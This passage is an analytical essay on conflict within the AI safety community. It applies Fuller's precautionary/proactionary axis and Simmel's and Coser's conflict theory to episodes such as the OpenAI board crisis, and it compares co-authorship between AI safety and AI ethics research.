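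*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) calls "safety" a "boundary object", a term loose enough for groups to cooperate without agreeing on what it means. In the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a safe system is one that has passed independent audits and does not discriminate. In SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, safety mainly meant preventing mass casualties and enormous financial damage. A system could meet either standard and fail the other. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris used the summit's own vocabulary to object to its priorities, asking whether an abusive partner's explicit deepfakes were not "existential" for the woman they threatened.

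The word "safety" is useful enough that people have reason to try to control how it is used. In *Sociology and the Politics of AI*, Gane and Burrows (2026) argue that talk of AI safety often makes private control of powerful systems look legitimate, because organisations that claim to protect humanity gain access to governments. They trace shared ideas and connections but do not claim to have shown causation. Their argument fits companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic better than it fits their main subject, Peter Thiel, who has turned against the safety movement.

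### Fuller's new political axis

Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, expects attitudes to risk to replace left and right as the main division in politics. In *The Future of Ideological Conflict* (Project Syndicate, 2012), he contrasted "precautionary" with "proactionary" policy. Precautionary policymakers concentrate on preventing the worst outcomes, while proactionary ones concentrate on gaining the best and accept that some experiments will go wrong. The word "proactionary" comes from the Extropian Max More.

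Fuller thinks each side will unite former opponents. On the precautionary side, conservatives who want to preserve what exists will join left-wingers who value community, while on the proactionary side, libertarians will join left-wingers who believe in progress directed by experts. He developed the idea with Veronika Lipińska in *The Proactionary Imperative*. According to David and Meredith's review, the book argues that fear of harm shackles human potential and that citizens have a "right" to liberate science.

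The idea has a transhumanist precursor in the 1973 manifesto for "Up-Wingers" by the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who later called himself FM-2030. He thought left and right were equally timid because both accepted ageing, death and life on Earth as permanent and hoped only to make people more comfortable. The Breakthrough Institute's interview with Fuller, *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part One*, presents his axis as the successor to FM-2030's.

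Fuller's axis only partly fits the dispute about AI, because it combines two questions: how much risk people should take, and whether humanity should try to escape its natural limits. On risk, Andreessen is proactionary and Yudkowsky, who would ban a technology before it has killed anyone, is precautionary. But Fuller's precautionary side includes environmentalists who answer no to the second question. Yudkowsky and Bostrom share their caution about AI, yet want to escape those limits as much as Andreessen and the other accelerationists do.

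*Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, by Alexander Thomas, illustrates the difficulty. Thomas supports the "down" side and presents longtermism, with its fear of extinction, as an ideology of the "up" side. He draws on the scholar Dan Zimmer's idea that both sides descend from cybernetics, the postwar study of control and communication in animals and machines. Up-wingers learned from it that life is information processing and came to prize intelligence, while down-wingers came to prize wisdom because they learned that living things depend on systems too complex to master. On this account, Bostrom is an up-winger even when he warns of disaster, because he thinks about the future in terms of ever more powerful minds.

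Some evidence supports Fuller's prediction that old opponents will become allies. Yudkowsky and Soares, who come from a movement with libertarian roots, have hosted the socialist senator Bernie Sanders. But the division between left and right remains. Thomas fears that technology billionaires are forming an alliance with the American right, which would tie one attitude to technology to the right. Fuller, whom Thomas calls a transhumanist, is also a participant in the dispute and wants the proactionary side to win.

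### Why quarrels among the like-minded can be bitter

Fuller's axis explains who might take which side, but not why the quarrel is so bitter among people who once ran conferences together. Simmel argued in his 1904 essay *The Sociology of Conflict* that the opposite of a social bond is indifference, not conflict, since people who fight still have something to do with each other. Opposition can even keep a relationship going, because someone who can object does not feel crushed and has less reason to leave. Simmel also thought that people with much in common often fight more bitterly than strangers, because a difference is more noticeable against a background of agreement and feels more like a betrayal.

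Coser (1956), in *The Functions of Social Conflict*, turned such observations into a theory. Members of a close group see each other often and put their whole lives into it, which gives them many occasions for anger, but they tend to suppress it because they fear damaging the relationship. When a conflict does break out, old grievances come out along with the new one, and everyone is deeply involved. Coser concludes that "the closer the group, the more intense the conflict". In looser groups, people disagree about many things with different opponents each time, so no single dispute divides everyone.

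Coser adds that a group can benefit from arguments about goals or interests as long as its members still share its basic assumptions, but an argument about those assumptions can break it up. A group in constant struggle with outsiders also tolerates less dissent, and its dissenters tend to leave or be forced out.

Neither Simmel nor Coser wrote about AI, and no well-known study seems to apply their theories to this dispute. Applying them here to evidence from the community's history is therefore an experiment, and other readers might do it differently.

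Before ChatGPT, the community resembled the medieval courts Simmel describes, where noblemen lived as the prince's guests and advised him while defending the nobility's interests against him. People at the time saw no contradiction in this, and advisers and opposition became separate institutions only later. Ben Goertzel was in much the same position in 2010, when he was nominally the Singularity Institute's director of research and publicly attacked its central idea.

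Coser's account of suppressed anger fits that period badly, because Extropians argued constantly and in public, and the organisers of the Singularity Summits invited critics. It fits the crisis at OpenAI better. The people involved worked closely together, and directors complained to one another in private about Sam Altman. When they finally acted, the dispute was as much about years of distrust as about any single event. Berkeley also looks like one of Coser's close groups, since people there may share a house, an employer and a donor with those they disagree with.

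A smaller episode shows how people who are close can take a disagreement as a betrayal. In *casebash's Shortform*, the forum user casebash complained that three people from one organisation had announced a start-up, and that groups which forecast or test AI should be more careful about whom they hire. The post called this "a massive burning of the commons", meaning that it had used up trust that everyone in the field depended on. The description fits Mechanize, whose three founders had worked at the forecasting group Epoch AI. Many other companies try to automate human work and don't provoke such a reaction from people who worry about AI, but these founders had belonged to the same circle and had been trusted accordingly.

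But closeness cannot explain the timing of the conflict. The two camps were at least as close in 2006 as in 2023, yet they became public enemies only after ChatGPT was released. Many accelerationists also never belonged to the community. Andreessen, for example, was a venture capitalist with investments to protect, and he would have had reason to oppose regulation even if he had never met a rationalist.

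Coser's remark about outside struggle helps explain why, once the camps had to persuade governments, a colleague who worked for the wrong company or accepted the wrong compromise became a liability. Yoshua Bengio, for example, called for safety-minded researchers to leave the leading AI companies. *The Conflict–Cohesion Hypothesis* (2011), a research review, reports that conflict between groups strengthens the emotional bonds within each group and encourages stereotypes of the other. It also notes that sociologists have paid less attention to the question in recent decades, so Coser's theory should not be treated as settled.

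The theory also suggests why the community has not broken in two. Its members disagree about pausing, China, government regulation and work inside AI companies, but the sides change from one question to the next. Altman and Jared Kaplan disagreed about how to measure a model's abilities, but both were willing to discuss limits on them. The argument over whether machines should eventually take over from people is more dangerous in Coser's terms. Both camps started from the assumption that superintelligence would, or at least should, be good for the people who created it. Someone who doesn't mind whether humans remain has given up that assumption, and there may be no compromise to offer them.

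### A contrast: AI safety and AI ethics

If closeness were the main cause of bitterness, AI safety researchers should get on tolerably well with AI ethics researchers, since the two groups are fairly distant. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured that distance by who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keyword lists and then a language model, and found 6,442 about safety or ethics. Of these, 45 percent used only safety keywords, 46 percent only ethics keywords, and 9 percent both.

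Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field, either safety or ethics, compared with about half if researchers had chosen their partners at random. There were about 2.8 collaborations within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every one between the two. The links between the fields depend on a small number of people. About 5 percent of the papers account for more than 85 percent of those links, and when Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one field rose to 90.7 percent.

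The separation is probably less complete than this suggests. The 83.1 percent matches a calculation that puts every author in one field or the other, but about half of the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both lists. Co-authorship also depends on who works in the same building and uses the same methods, so two people who read each other's work carefully may never write together. Roytburg and Miller see much common ground. Ethics researchers who want companies to explain automated decisions and safety researchers who study the inside of neural networks both want to know why a system did what it did.

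Nobody has made a comparable map of AI optimists and the extinction-risk camp. Many of them don't publish at academic conferences, so the evidence for their closeness comes from mailing lists, conference programmes, investments and friendships. This is strong evidence that they knew each other, but it can't be compared with the 83.1 percent to show which pair of groups is closer.

Even so, the quarrel between safety and ethics shows that people need not be close to fight bitterly. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender are among the movement's harshest critics, though they never belonged to it. They fight with it because they compete for journalists' attention and for influence over the law. Torres, by contrast, told Hendrix of having spent ten years in the movement, working largely on AI safety, before turning to AI ethics. Torres also helped write the most sweeping indictment of the movement, which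 fits Simmel's view that closeness can make conflict more bitter.
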